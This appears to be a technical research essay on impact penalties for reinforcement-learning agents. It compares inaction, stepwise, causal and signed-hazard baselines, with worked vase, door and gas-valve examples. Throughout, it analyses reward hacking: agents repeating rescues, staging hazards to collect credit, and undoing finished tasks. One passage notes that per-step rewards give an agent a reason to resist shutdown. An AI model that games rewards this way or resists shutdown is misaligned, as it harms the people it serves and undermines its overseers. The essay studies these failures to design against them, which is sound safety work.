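In practice this means rewarding a state instead of an event, so the agent receives a reward at every step the vase is off the belt instead of once, when it takes the vase off. In the 20-step episode from the previous section, a lasting rescue incurs a penalty of 1 at each of the 17 steps at which it differs from the inaction baseline. If the single reward of 50 is replaced with 3 per step, an agent that leaves the vase safe finishes with 17 × (3 − 1) = 34. An agent that puts the vase back after two steps earns 6, incurs four steps of penalty before the vase breaks, and finishes with 2.

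This result doesn't depend on the penalty weight. If the reward is ρ per step and the penalty is β per step, a lasting rescue is worth 17(ρ − β) and a reversed one is worth 2ρ − 4β. If ρ is greater than β, the agent does best by keeping the vase safe. If ρ is smaller, both totals are negative, so the agent never touches the vase. With the single reward of 50, by contrast, a rescued vase ended up broken at every penalty weight above zero.

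A state-based reward also stops the agent from repeating a rescue to earn the reward again. Krakovna told AXRP that the agent did this in her first version of the conveyor-belt world, repeatedly putting the vase on the belt and taking it off. She fixed it by changing the layout so that the agent can't catch up with a vase it has put back on the belt. She called the fix a hack and said a more realistic world would probably allow the repetition.

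If the agent could take the vase off the belt at step 3 and at every second step after that, it would make nine rescues and earn 450, at 50 each. A penalty of 1 per step or per action would take away less than 20, so neither inaction baseline would prevent the behaviour. If the reward were instead 3 for each step the vase spends off the belt, the same routine would earn 27, while a single lasting rescue would earn 51. A vase that was never in danger would also earn as much per step as a rescued one, so the agent would gain nothing by putting a safe vase on the belt.

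For designers who can't write such a reward, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the agent receives its 50 for rescuing the vase, the comparison world begins with the vase off the belt, so the agent isn't penalized for leaving it there. In the door example, the agent receives the reward only at the store, so until then it is still compared with a world in which it stayed at home. Rollouts are still necessary at each restart. Without them, if the agent reached the store before the wind reached the vase, the comparison would restart with the door already open, and the agent would never be penalized for the breakage.

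### Objections to rewarding the finished state

Lindner and colleagues accept that some offsetting is desirable, but they raise three objections to this remedy.

One problem is that a finished task can have harmful consequences, and a reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also be high enough to make it seek the finished state despite the harm. In the example above, the agent gains 3 per step for a safe vase and loses 1, for a net gain of 2. If the only way to keep the vase safe were to do some other lasting damage with a penalty of 1.5 per step, the agent would do the damage. A single reward can also outweigh side effects, but a designer who raises the state-based reward to protect the result also increases the damage the agent will accept to obtain it.

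Many tasks also have no finished state. An agent that runs a chemical plant, for example, earns reward for as long as it produces. Vika's fallback doesn't help here, because it depends on rewards being rare. If the agent earned reward at every step, its baseline would restart at every step, making it the same as the stepwise baseline.

The remaining objection is that an agent that earns 3 at every step for a safe vase has a reason to stay on, whereas one that has already collected its only reward loses nothing from the task if someone switches it off. The problem is less serious if the designer keeps counting the reward after shutdown. A vase off the belt stays there while the agent is off, so the agent would lose nothing. It would still have a reason to resist shutdown if the result needed upkeep, or if it expected people to put the vase back on the belt.

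A further difficulty came up in the 2021 interview, though the interview contains no point-by-point reply to Lindner and colleagues. Filan asked Krakovna about an agent that finds a cure for cancer. People want the cure because patients will live longer and do things with the extra years, and nobody could write all of that into a reward function. Lindner and colleagues similarly observe that the consequences of a task are often the reason for doing it, and that the agent earns no reward for those the designer leaves out.

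This objection seems more damaging than the others, because the protection against offsetting can fail over time. Suppose the agent earns 3 per step while the cure is in use. As more patients survive, the world differs more from the inaction baseline, in which there is no cure. Once the penalty for that difference exceeds 3 per step, the agent would gain by withdrawing the cure if that brought the world back towards the baseline. The vase example avoids this problem only because the penalty for saving the vase stays the same.

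Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that she was not sure how to handle such cases. She suggested building in some information about human preferences, or resetting the baseline when the agent completes its task, and called these ideas "a bit hacky".

### The cost of a long comparison

As Krakovna herself said in the interview, the inaction baseline becomes less relevant the longer the agent runs. After a household robot had worked for a year, the penalty would compare the house with one in which the robot had stood idle all year. Naiff and Goel add that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. As a compromise, they suggest that the agent choose a plan for a fixed number of steps and compare it with doing nothing for the same number of steps. With a long enough window, the agent would have a reason to close the door on its way out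 but not to reverse last year's work. It could still offset task effects within the window, and the penalty would miss effects that arrive after the window ends.

The comparison is also harder to compute. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open problems in negative side effect minimization*, argue without experiments that simulating an idle agent from the start accumulates so much uncertainty that nobody could compute the penalty properly in a complex world. They consider this a bigger problem here than for stepwise methods, whose simulations start from the last step.

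The inaction baseline is also harder to use with standard reinforcement learning methods, because it depends on how many steps have passed, whereas the stepwise baseline needs only the previous state. Vika proposes either drawing one comparison state at random from the future in which the agent does nothing, or computing a single penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole plan with inaction. The first option needs only predictions of what happens when the agent does nothing, while the second needs a complete model of the environment.

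### What the 2020 experiments tested

Krakovna and colleagues ran their new method, which uses the inaction baseline, on the sushi belt and on four boards that test for side effects. In one of these boards, called Vase, the vase stands on the shortest path to the goal rather than on a belt. The others are the box world and two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the agent may trap boxes against the walls while collecting coins.

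An agent with no auxiliary reward caused one side effect per episode in the vase and box worlds, two in one Sokoban world and three in the other. The exact version of the new method caused none and did not interfere with the sushi, but it ran out of memory on the largest board. A neural-network approximation averaged between 0.12 and 1.04 side effects per episode across boards and interfered with the sushi in about one episode in 20. The agents had no simulator for the comparison world, so they built a model of it from their own experience of doing nothing. On these small boards, this worked about as well as an exact model.

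None of the five boards tests offsetting, because none has a door the agent could close or a rescued vase it could put back. The experiments show that a penalty with the inaction baseline can prevent side effects and interference in small worlds. But the argument that it handles wanted and unwanted undoing correctly, given a state-based reward, rests on the worked examples.

The revision has not settled the choice of baseline for other researchers. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, published in 2025, still uses the stepwise baseline. Krakovna told AXRP that she found all the existing baselines unsatisfying and would not be surprised if nobody had yet proposed the best one. Lindner and colleagues also call for a new baseline and sketch one that would use cause and effect to decide what the agent may undo.

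## The case for sorting wanted from unwanted undoing by cause

Lindner and colleagues argue that neither inaction baseline can deal with offsetting, because each treats all undoing alike. The stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to undo anything, while the inaction baseline gives it a reason to undo everything. The open front door was a means to the task, whereas the rescued vase being intact is a result of it, and Lindner and colleagues propose a baseline that depends on this causal difference.

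### Protecting what follows from the goal

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each feature of the world and an arrow from each node to the nodes it directly influences, which are its children. A node's children, their children, and so on are all downstream of it.

The designer draws such a graph of the agent and its environment and marks the goal. The agent may not interfere with the goal's children, but it may undo its other effects. Lindner and colleagues sketch this in a paragraph, for tasks where the agent must reach a particular state, and give no formula or experiment.

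One way to turn the sketch into a penalty is to use the stepwise inaction baseline for the goal and everything downstream of it, and the inaction baseline for everything else.

In the conveyor-belt world, the goal is to have the vase off the belt, and achieving that keeps the vase whole. The agent therefore finishes with 49 if it leaves the vase safe and 48 if it puts it back, as under the stepwise baseline. In the door example, the goal is to be at the store. The vase in the house breaks because of the open door and the wind, not because the agent reached the store. The penalty therefore compares this vase with the one in a world where the agent stayed at home. The agent receives a penalty of 10 for leaving the door open and none for closing it, so it behaves well in both examples.

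A rule that protects only the goal's children is too narrow, however. If the owner puts flowers in the rescued vase, the flowers are a child of the intact vase and a grandchild of the goal, so the rule would give the agent a reason to take them out again. The rule has to cover everything downstream of the goal, which makes the harder cases more difficult.

### Harder cases

Some effects are both a means to the goal and downstream of it. Suppose an agent's task is to let a guest into the house. The agent opens the door, and the guest, once inside, keeps it open while she fetches her luggage. Causal graphs of this kind have no loops, so the designer needs one node for the door before she enters and another for afterwards. The later node is downstream of the goal, so the agent is not allowed to close the door, which is right while the guest is going in and out.

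But a graph shows what can influence what, and here the designer needs to know what actually influenced the door. The arrow from the guest to the door is there even if she goes straight to bed. In that case the door is open only because the agent left it open, and the agent should close it. Lindner and colleagues recognise that it is hard to tell the consequences of a finished task from states that could have come about anyway.

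Success can also have consequences that somebody ought to undo. In the power-plant case from the previous section, the agent should clean up the pollution and leave the plant standing. If it may not undo anything downstream of the finished plant, it can clear rubble from the building site but not waste from running the plant, which is probably the worse problem.

The designer could list the bad consequences by hand, but a penalty on impact was supposed to make that unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues run into the same problem with deviation measures. In their chemical plant example, a penalty on the total mass of waste can lead the agent to choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces only harmless products.

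The chemical plant also has no goal state. If the designer marked the output of every step as a goal, the set of protected effects would keep growing, because Monday's output pays for Tuesday's materials, and before long almost everything at the plant depends on some earlier output.

Lindner and colleagues call such tasks an open issue and suggest using causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and for what it is trying to maximize. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to use such a diagram to determine what an agent has an incentive to observe or control. The paper covers a single decision, but the agent at the plant makes one at every step.

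### A time limit instead of a graph

The compromise in Naiff and Goel's review is to compare a plan with inaction over a fixed number of steps, which does not require a causal graph. After those steps, a change is part of the starting point for the next comparison.

The limit is meant to protect older changes that people rely on, but age is only a rough sign of reliance. People may start using a new footbridge within minutes, and a scaffold may stand for a year without anybody needing it.

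A window of one step amounts to the stepwise baseline, and a window as long as the episode amounts to the inaction baseline. Between these, the length matters a good deal. In the example of the rescue worth 50 with a penalty of 1 per step, if the window ends w steps after the rescue, an agent that leaves the vase safe incurs a total penalty of w. An agent that puts it back is penalized only for the four steps before the vase breaks, or for w steps if the window ends sooner.

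| Window after the rescue | Leaves the vase safe | Puts the vase back |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50 − 3 = 47 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| 4 steps | 50 − 4 = 46 | 50 − 4 = 46 |
| 10 steps | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 4 = 46 |

With a window of four steps or fewer, the agent gains nothing by breaking the vase. The door example calls for a longer window. If the wind takes six steps to knock the vase over, a four-step window closes before there is any damage, and the next comparison starts with the door already open. The agent never pays for the breakage. (Naiff and Goel offer the window as a way to avoid fixed inaction rollouts, which would have predicted it.)

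The window therefore has to be longer than the time side effects take to appear and shorter than the time the agent needs to benefit from undoing its task. An agent that faced both situations would need a window of at least six steps and at most four. Naiff and Goel accept that some unwanted undoing will happen inside the window and suggest it may not be too bad. That seems too generous in the case of the vase, because breaking it early does as much damage as breaking it late.

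### A leak that the agent opened itself

The robot in the earlier example earns 5 for each gas leak it closes. Its goal is a closed leak, and the house not burning down is a consequence of that. If the causal rule is a strict prohibition, it prevents one trick, reopening a valve the robot has closed, because the closed valve is now a result of the robot's task.

The rule does not stop the robot from opening a valve for the first time. At that point the robot has not reached any goal, so there are no results to protect. The leak it makes is upstream of the goal, so the robot is free to undo it. In a house with ten valves, the robot could open and close each one and earn 50. The graph contains an arrow from the robot's action to the leak, but the rule uses only the arrows that lead away from the goal.

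A time limit works no better here. If the robot opens and closes a valve within the window, it incurs the penalty of 2 from the earlier table and still gains 3. If the leak outlasts the window, the next comparison begins with gas escaping, just as it would if the robot had found the leak instead of causing it.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the actions of AI agents, has a similar gap. It counts a change to an outside system, such as a database or a ledger, as a side effect only if the agent cannot freely and immediately reverse it within agreed limits on time and cost. An agent that introduced a fault it could repair at once would pay nothing for the fault and might then earn credit for repairing it.

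### Tracing a hazard to its maker

To refuse credit for a staged hazard, a designer has to determine whether the agent caused it. An obvious test is whether the hazard would exist if the agent had done nothing. This test fails if a robot opens a valve a second before the valve would have burst, because there would have been a leak either way.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a definition of causation that handles such cases. To test whether an action caused an outcome, we may remove the action while holding other facts at their actual values. The valve did not in fact burst. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the robot's action, there is no leak, so the robot caused the leak.

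*AUDITA* (2026) applies the same definition to accidents involving several AI agents. The system first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, then tests the rest and grades each agent's responsibility. Deciding causation under this definition is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, so the system searches exhaustively through a limited part of the incident. AUDITA is for outcomes that were actually bad, but an auditor could use the same definition to ask what caused a leak that somebody closed in time.

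Hazards that an agent merely lets arise are harder to classify. For Beckers and colleagues, a failure to act can count as a cause, and Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that this blames too many people. In their example, an officer does not swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried to save him, a different sniper would have shot the soldier, so he dies in both cases. But if one holds fixed that the other sniper did not fire, the officer's inaction becomes a cause of the death.

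*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) defines responsibility more broadly still: an agent is responsible for an outcome if at some point it could have ensured that the outcome didn't happen. Under this definition, a robot that opened a valve and a robot that only walked past the leak would both be responsible.

Richens and colleagues handle omissions by choosing a default action for each case. A bystander with no duty of care does no harm by leaving a patient untreated, while a doctor whose guidelines require treatment does. Beckers and colleagues instead choose a default level of well-being, so a waiter who gets no tip suffers harm in the United States but not in countries where nobody expects to tip. Whether a robot staged a leak by letting a valve wear out would similarly depend on whether maintaining the valve was its job. The designer has to decide whether it was,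 because the causal graph is the same either way.

### Dangers that never do damage

Definitions of harm can separate two identical outcomes by their causes. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but half of the people killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it. Writing U for how well off the patient is, they define harm as the expected value of

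max( U(default action) − U(actual action), 0 )

The first treatment has a harm of 0 and the second a harm of 0.1. An agent that subtracts a multiple of this harm from its objective will choose the first.

Beckers and colleagues consider a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a fence, injuring its passenger. They conclude that the car harmed the passenger but did not "strictly" harm him, because a collision would have been worse. Now suppose the car had created the emergency by driving too fast. Their definition counts the choice to speed as strict harm, because the passenger would not have been hurt at a lower speed. The definition can therefore distinguish a hazard the car created from one it encountered, when somebody ends up injured.

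A successfully staged hazard injures nobody. The robot closes the valve in time, the house is as safe as it would have been by default, and there is no harm under either definition.

Richens and colleagues raise a related objection to the definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues. Bob has $1, Alice steals K dollars from him, and Eve takes pity and gives him K dollars. Bob has $1 again, so by that definition the theft was harmless. Richens and colleagues respond with a path-specific version of their own measure, which follows only some of the arrows in the causal graph. They hold Eve's gift fixed and remove the theft. Bob would then have 1 + K dollars, so the theft cost him K dollars.

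The same calculation does not work for the leak, because removing the opening of the valve while holding its closing fixed leaves the house undamaged, just as it actually is. Closing a valve has no benefit unless someone opened it, whereas Eve's gift is worth K dollars with or without a theft. To detect the staged leak, the measure would have to count the danger itself, for instance as the rise in hazard level from 0 to 1 when the valve opens.

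Newer work that measures harm step by step can also miss delayed harm and then ignore who caused it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) penalizes an action according to the probability that its immediate outcome is worse than that of a reference action from the same state. If gas takes time to build up, opening a valve does no immediate damage and incurs no penalty. At the next step, the leak is part of the current state, and the penalty is the same whoever caused the leak. The harm measure in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) likewise compares two decisions within a given context. A designer could add a record of who opened each valve to the state, but would still have to write a rule for using it.

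### Removing the reason to make a hazard

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the incentive instead of assigning blame afterwards. The designer picks out a "delicate" part of the world that the agent should not use as a means to an end. The agent then maximizes its reward as if its own actions had no effect on that part.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent evaluates the short way as if the person were still blocking it, so it takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

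This comes closer to what a designer would want for the gas leaks than the definitions of harm do. Suppose the state of each valve is delicate. A robot deciding whether to open a closed valve would evaluate its later steps as if the valve were still closed, so it would expect no leak and no reward. If it came across a leak, it would take the open valve as given and earn 5 for closing it.

The method works here only if the reward is for the act of closing the valve. If the reward were for the valve being closed, it would depend on the delicate state, and the robot would have no reason to close any leak. Rewarding the act conflicts with the previous section's remedy for offsetting, which was to reward the finished state.

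Carelessness is another problem. Farquhar and colleagues gave their agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short way, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. They also tested the method on a simulated recommendation system, with users' preferences as the delicate state. Preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only where an agent is unlikely to do damage without trying. A robot that kept knocking valves open by accident would have no reason to be more careful, and it would earn 5 for every leak it then closed.

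## The case for charging and refunding hazards on one scale

A robot that gets 5 points for every leak it closes, and no penalty for the leaks it opens, has no reason to be careful with valves. A 5-point penalty for every leak it opens would give it one. A designer can extend this to all kinds of hazards by penalizing the agent for any rise in the hazard level H (the total harm expected if the agent does nothing from then on) and rewarding it at the same rate for any fall.

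None of the works discussed so far states the rule in exactly this form. The derivation below is new here, although its main step is standard in reinforcement learning.

### Why the credits cancel

Let the credit for taking action a in state s be the hazard level to expect after a no-op, minus the hazard level to expect after a:

C(s, a) = E[H | no-op] − E[H | a]

This is the stepwise baseline with rollouts, but with the difference neither truncated nor made absolute, so an improvement brings a payment.

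While the agent does nothing, H does not change on average. The expected hazard level after a no-op is therefore just H(s), and

C(s, a) = H(s) − E[H | a]

Now add up the credits over a job of T steps. Each hazard level along the way appears once with a minus sign, as the result of one action, and once with a plus sign, as the starting point of the next. These cancel, and on average the total is

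H(s₀) − H(s_T)

which is the hazard level at the start minus the hazard level at the end.

With the leaking stove, where H = 50, an agent that closes the valve earns 50. If it first opens a window and this lowers H to 20, it earns 30 for the window and 20 for the valve. An agent that opens a sound valve loses as much as it later earns for closing it. In the house with ten valves, the robot could previously earn 50 for each valve it opened and closed. Doing this with all ten would now take twenty steps and earn a net total of zero.

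The cancellation holds on average, but not on every run. An agent that stands by while the stove leaks gets a credit of zero, whether or not the fire breaks out. A designer could instead credit the agent with the observed change, H(s) − H(s′), where s′ is the state that follows. The sum would then be exact on every run, but good or bad luck would change the agent's credit. Its expected total would be the same.

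The rule doesn't depend on who caused a hazard, which helps with cases that were difficult for the causal definitions. Suppose a valve is about to burst, and the robot opens it a second early. H was already 50 because a fire was likely anyway, so opening the valve adds no penalty. The robot earns 50 only if it leaves the house without a leak, and it could have earned the same 50 by replacing the valve beforehand. A robot that watches a valve wear out and then replaces it also earns no more than one that maintains it from the start. If escaping gas does damage of 5 in the meantime, the robot that waited earns 5 less, because H can no longer fall below 5.

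This argument requires that the agent's model of the world be exact, that rollouts have no time limit, that there be no discounting, and that the measure of harm stay fixed for the whole job. The credit must also replace any separate reward for rescues, since such a reward would still make it worthwhile for the robot to open valves. If any of these conditions fails, the robot may again gain from staging a hazard.

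### The vase and the door under one rule

The conveyor belt and front door examples favored different baselines. Suppose that in both examples a broken vase is a harm of 10 and nothing else counts as harm.

| What the agent does | Hazard level before and after | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the vase off the belt | 10 → 0 | +10 |
| Puts the vase back on the belt | 0 → 10 | −10 |
| Stands by while the vase breaks | 10 → 10 | 0 |
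| Opens the front door | 0 → 10 | −10 |
| Closes the front door | 10 → 0 | +10 |
| Walks to the store with the door open | 10 → 10 | 0 |

The vase on the belt will break unless the agent acts, so H starts at 10. With the single reward of 50 from the earlier example, an agent that rescues the vase and leaves it safe finishes with 60, and one that puts it back finishes with 50. If the designer weights the credit by β, the totals become 50 + 10β and 50, so leaving the vase safe scores higher for any positive β. Under the inaction baseline, the vase ended up broken at every positive weight.

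The agent would still gain from repeated rescues, however, because each one earns the reward of 50. Without that reward, nine rescues would add 90 and the eight returns between them would subtract 80, leaving 10, the same as for one rescue.

In the front-door example, the agent loses 10 for opening the door and gets 10 back for closing it. If the trip to the store is worth 8, the agent ends up with 8 by closing the door or −2 by leaving it open, so it goes out and closes the door. Under the truncated stepwise penalty, it stayed at home. Its preferences are also consistent over time, because once it is outside, closing the door is still worth 10 to it and takes one extra step.

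A stepwise penalty that can't fall below zero gives the agent no reason to undo a delayed effect. Krakovna and colleagues turned to the inaction baseline in 2020 because of this problem, but a signed penalty avoids it by going negative when the agent removes the danger, which cancels the earlier penalty.

Using one scale also gives the right incentives in some of the harder cases. An agent that builds a power plant can earn credit by cleaning up the pollution, but it gains nothing by dismantling the plant, provided the plant itself is not a harm. The factory robot has no reason to take its car apart, because the car incurs no ongoing penalty.

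The cure for cancer was the most awkward case for the inaction baseline, since the penalty grew as more patients survived. Under a single scale, the cure lowers H by the harm it will prevent, and withdrawing it would bring back most of that harm, for which the agent would be charged in full. The designer has to count early death as a harm but doesn't have to foresee what patients will do with their extra years. The task also doesn't need a finished state, so the rule could apply to a chemical plant that runs for as long as anybody wants its product.

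### What the designer has to specify

The rule works in these cases because H is already defined so that a broken vase counts as bad and a finished power plant does not. Somebody has to supply that information, and researchers proposed impact penalties largely to avoid needing it. For example, the relative reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues penalizes the agent for a broken vase whether or not anybody thought about vases.

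A signed measure makes sense only if the designer knows which changes are good, because it rewards some changes as improvements. Suppose a designer took attainable utility, with its random auxiliary rewards, and kept the sign of each change. The agent would then earn credit for becoming better able to do almost anything, including avoid shutdown.

The chemical plant that Lindner and colleagues describe best illustrates why this knowledge is useful. Suppose one reaction gives off a tonne of toxic waste a day and another gives off five tonnes of oxygen. A penalty on the mass of waste favours the toxic reaction. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the plant stands idle if the weight is high and may still release the toxic waste if it is low.

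If the designer assigns toxic waste a harm of 20 per tonne and oxygen a harm of 0, the toxic reaction adds 20 a day to the agent's penalty and the reaction that produces oxygen adds nothing. If H also includes the harm from carbon dioxide, an agent that sequesters it earns credit for every tonne.

But Lindner and colleagues also stipulate that the designer does not know the reactions. Suppose one of them gives off a poisonous compound that nobody thought to list. In H, that compound has a harm of zero, the same as oxygen, so the agent is free to release any amount of it. The penalty on mass would at least have applied to every tonne. An impact penalty therefore tends to make the agent avoid whatever the designer forgot, while a measure of harm lets the agent ignore it.

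Impact penalties still need some values. Lindner and colleagues note that a designer can build some into attainable utility through the choice of value functions, but how to choose them remains an open problem. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI whose actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, enough to shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that anyone measuring impact must specify what is relevant to people.

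Specifying what is relevant is easier than specifying what is harmful. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal that tracks billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalizes any departure from their expected values. Someone has to choose the features but doesn't have to decide whether the price should go up or down. People may also agree more easily on how big an event is than on whether it is good. In Naiff and Goel's example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have recognised the invasion of Poland as a large event.

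Overestimating an impact is also safer under an impact penalty than under a signed measure. Naiff and Goel point out that under a penalty, an overestimate makes the agent more cautious than necessary, so it performs somewhat worse. They suggest counting an act as impactful if it is impactful to anybody. Under a signed measure, if the designer rates a harmless lit candle as a harm of 3, the agent earns 3 for blowing it out, even in a house where people want candlelight. Some conflict remains even when the rating is accurate, since people sometimes want to run a real risk.

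A designer could keep an ordinary impact penalty alongside the credits, to cover what H leaves out. In the door example, suppose this penalty is stepwise and truncated, has a weight of 1, and also counts the broken vase as 10. The agent loses 20 for opening the door and regains 10 for closing it, so it would close the door if it went out. But a trip worth 8 would leave it with −2, so it stays at home again. If the penalty uses absolute differences instead, the penalty for closing the door cancels the refund, and the agent has no reason to close it. The truncated version seems better, although it brings back some of the overcaution that the refund was meant to remove.

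### The same formula in reward shaping

Researchers had met a form of the staged hazard long before they worked on impact penalties. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, for instance by rewarding progress toward its goal. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) recalls that in early attempts, agents that earned a bonus in one area of the environment learned to return there repeatedly for more reward, because leaving carried no penalty.

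Ng, Harada and Russell found the remedy in 1999. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then brings an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent pays on leaving a promising state roughly what it earned on arriving. They proved that an extra reward of this form leaves the optimal policy, the best way of acting in every state, exactly as it was.

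Credits for hazards fit the formula if Φ(s) = −H(s), so that safer states have a higher potential. The extra reward is then H(s) − γH(s′), which without discounting is the credit derived above. The theorem holds for any function Φ, so a designer who bases the credit directly on the difference in H between two states gets the cancellation even if H is wrong. But the agent may then gain or lose reward by doing nothing.

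Unfortunately, the theorem also implies that the extra reward gives the agent no reason to reduce hazards, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This applies to tasks that never end, when γ is below 1. Suppose H = 50 and γ = 0.99, and the agent finds a leaking stove. If it closes the valve at once, it earns 50 and nothing more. If it leaves the valve alone, it earns 50 − 0.99 × 50 = 0.5 at every step, for a discounted sum of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. The totals are equal, so the agent will close the valve only if its task gives it a reason to.

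The same is true of any other behaviour. In a proof by Grześ, the extra rewards add up to an amount that depends only on where the agent starts. For hazards, that amount is H(s₀). The agent therefore gains nothing by staging hazards, but a designer could get the same result simply by not rewarding hazard removal.

### A charge on what is left at the end

Most actual jobs end, and this changes the result. Grześ shows that over N steps the extra rewards add up to

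γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

With the potential Φ = −H, the sum is H(s₀) − γᴺH(s_N). The agent can't change the first term, so its actions affect only the second, which subtracts the discounted hazard that remains when it stops.

Grześ treats the leftover term as a fault because shaping is supposed to help an agent learn a task without changing what it should do. In one example, the agent can finish in a state worth 100 or in one worth nothing. If the worthless state has a potential of 1,000 and the valuable one has a potential of 10, the agent chooses the worthless state at any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1. If a lower potential represents a greater hazard, the agent is giving up a reward of 100 to avoid leaving behind a hazard that is greater by 990, which is what a safety designer would want it to do.

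Grześ recommends setting the potential to zero in whatever state the run stops. This is right for ordinary shaping, and a programmer could easily carry it over by habit. But it is wrong for a designer who wants hazard reduction, because it treats the final hazard level as zero. With γ = 1, an agent that had ignored the leak all along would receive 50 on the last step, as though it had closed the valve.

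With discounting, the length of the job matters a great deal:

| Steps until the job ends | Cost of leaving a hazard of 50, with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 40.9 |
| 100 | 18.3 |
| 500 | 0.3 |

With discounting, almost any inconvenience would outweigh the charge in a 500-step job. Without it, the charge is 50 however long the job lasts. The case for crediting hazard removal is therefore strongest when the job has a definite end and the charge is not discounted.

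For a job that has no end, the designer could discount the agent's rewards as usual but use the plain difference H(s) − H(s′) for charges and refunds. Grześ notes that a plain difference can change the optimal policy, and here the designer wants it to change. Closing the valve earns 50 at once, and leaving it alone earns nothing. However, charges and refunds at different times no longer cancel exactly. In the round trip with the valve, the agent is charged 1 for opening it and refunded 1 two steps later. That refund is worth 0.98 at the start, so the agent loses 0.02.

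Since only the hazard at the end counts in an undiscounted job, the designer could replace the charges and credits at each step with a single charge when the agent stops, and the incentives would be the same. But feedback at each step helps the agent learn. An agent charged only at the end has to work out which of its many actions made the house more dangerous, and Grześ describes shaping as a way for agents to detect such long-term consequences sooner, with less experience. With a single charge, though, someone has to estimate H only once. That estimate must still account for later harm, since a valve left open may not cause a fire until long after the agent has gone.

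The distance-impact penalty of Griffin and colleagues applies the same arithmetic to impact. Its potential is the negative of the distance from the baseline, so the total depends only on the agent's final impact. Griffin and colleagues extend results on reward shaping to determine when a badly chosen penalty leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and they bound the error when it does not. They report that in gridworlds the penalty prevented side effects while letting agents complete their tasks. This is encouraging for charging by the final state, but they measure distance rather than harm.

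In the conveyor belt example, suppose the designer penalizes distance from the inaction baseline, in which the vase breaks. Rescuing the vase moves the outcome away from that baseline, so if the vase is still intact at the end, the agent is charged. If the agent puts the vase back and lets it break, it gets the charge refunded and keeps its reward for the rescue. If the penalty uses H instead of distance, the agent gets a refund for the rescue and a charge for putting the vase back. Charges and refunds cancel in the same way under both penalties, so the designer's judgement that a broken vase is a harm keeps the vase safe, not the cancellation.

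## When creating and removing a hazard still pays

Charges and refunds cancel when the designer computes both from the same exact hazard level H. Few designers will have an exact H, and many will want to adjust the rates, shorten the forecasts or discount the credits. Some of these changes are harmless, but others let the agent gain by creating a hazard and then removing it. In a simplified world, an exact condition determines which changes are harmless.

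### The condition for a world without paying loops

Take a world with a finite number of states, no chance events and no discounting. Let c(s, s′) be the credit an agent gets for moving from state s to state s′, with a negative credit meaning a charge. A loop is a route that ends in the state where it began, and it pays if the credits along it add up to more than zero. No loop pays exactly when some function Φ assigns a number to each state such that, for every possible move,

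c(s, s′) ≤ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ assigns each state a number. Under the condition, when an agent raises Φ, it gains no more credit than the increase, and when it lowers Φ, it loses at least as much credit as the decrease. If the agent returns to its starting state, the total increase in Φ equals the total decrease, so it can't gain credit overall.

That argument is half of the proof. For the other half, suppose that no loop has positive total credit, and let Φ(s) be the largest total credit of any route ending in s, wherever it begins. (A route with no steps has zero credit.) This maximum exists because cutting a loop out of a route never lowers its total, so we need to consider only routes that visit no state twice, and there are finitely many of those. Extending the best route to s by one move, to s′, gives a route with total credit Φ(s) + c(s, s′). The best route to s′ has at least that much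 credit, so Φ(s′) ≥ Φ(s) + c(s, s′), which is the condition.

This is a known theorem about networks. Lecture notes by Rekha Thomas state that a network has a "feasible potential" exactly when none of its cycles has a negative total cost. The notes are about detecting such cycles, so in a gridworld a designer could use a program to check a credit scheme before training any agent.

A non-negative penalty passes the test with Φ = 0 everywhere, because its credits are never above zero. The exact signed measure passes with Φ = −H. The task reward of 5 for each closed leak fails. Opening a valve earns 0, so Φ would have to be at least as high in the open state as in the closed one, but closing the valve earns 5, so Φ would also have to be at least 5 higher in the closed state. If two schemes pass, their combination also passes, because their Φ values can be added. Adding a non-negative impact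 penalty to a passing credit scheme therefore cannot create a loop that earns net credit.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common overstatement by noting that the potential formula allows positive rewards on individual steps of a cycle, although no policy can raise its discounted return by going around the cycle.

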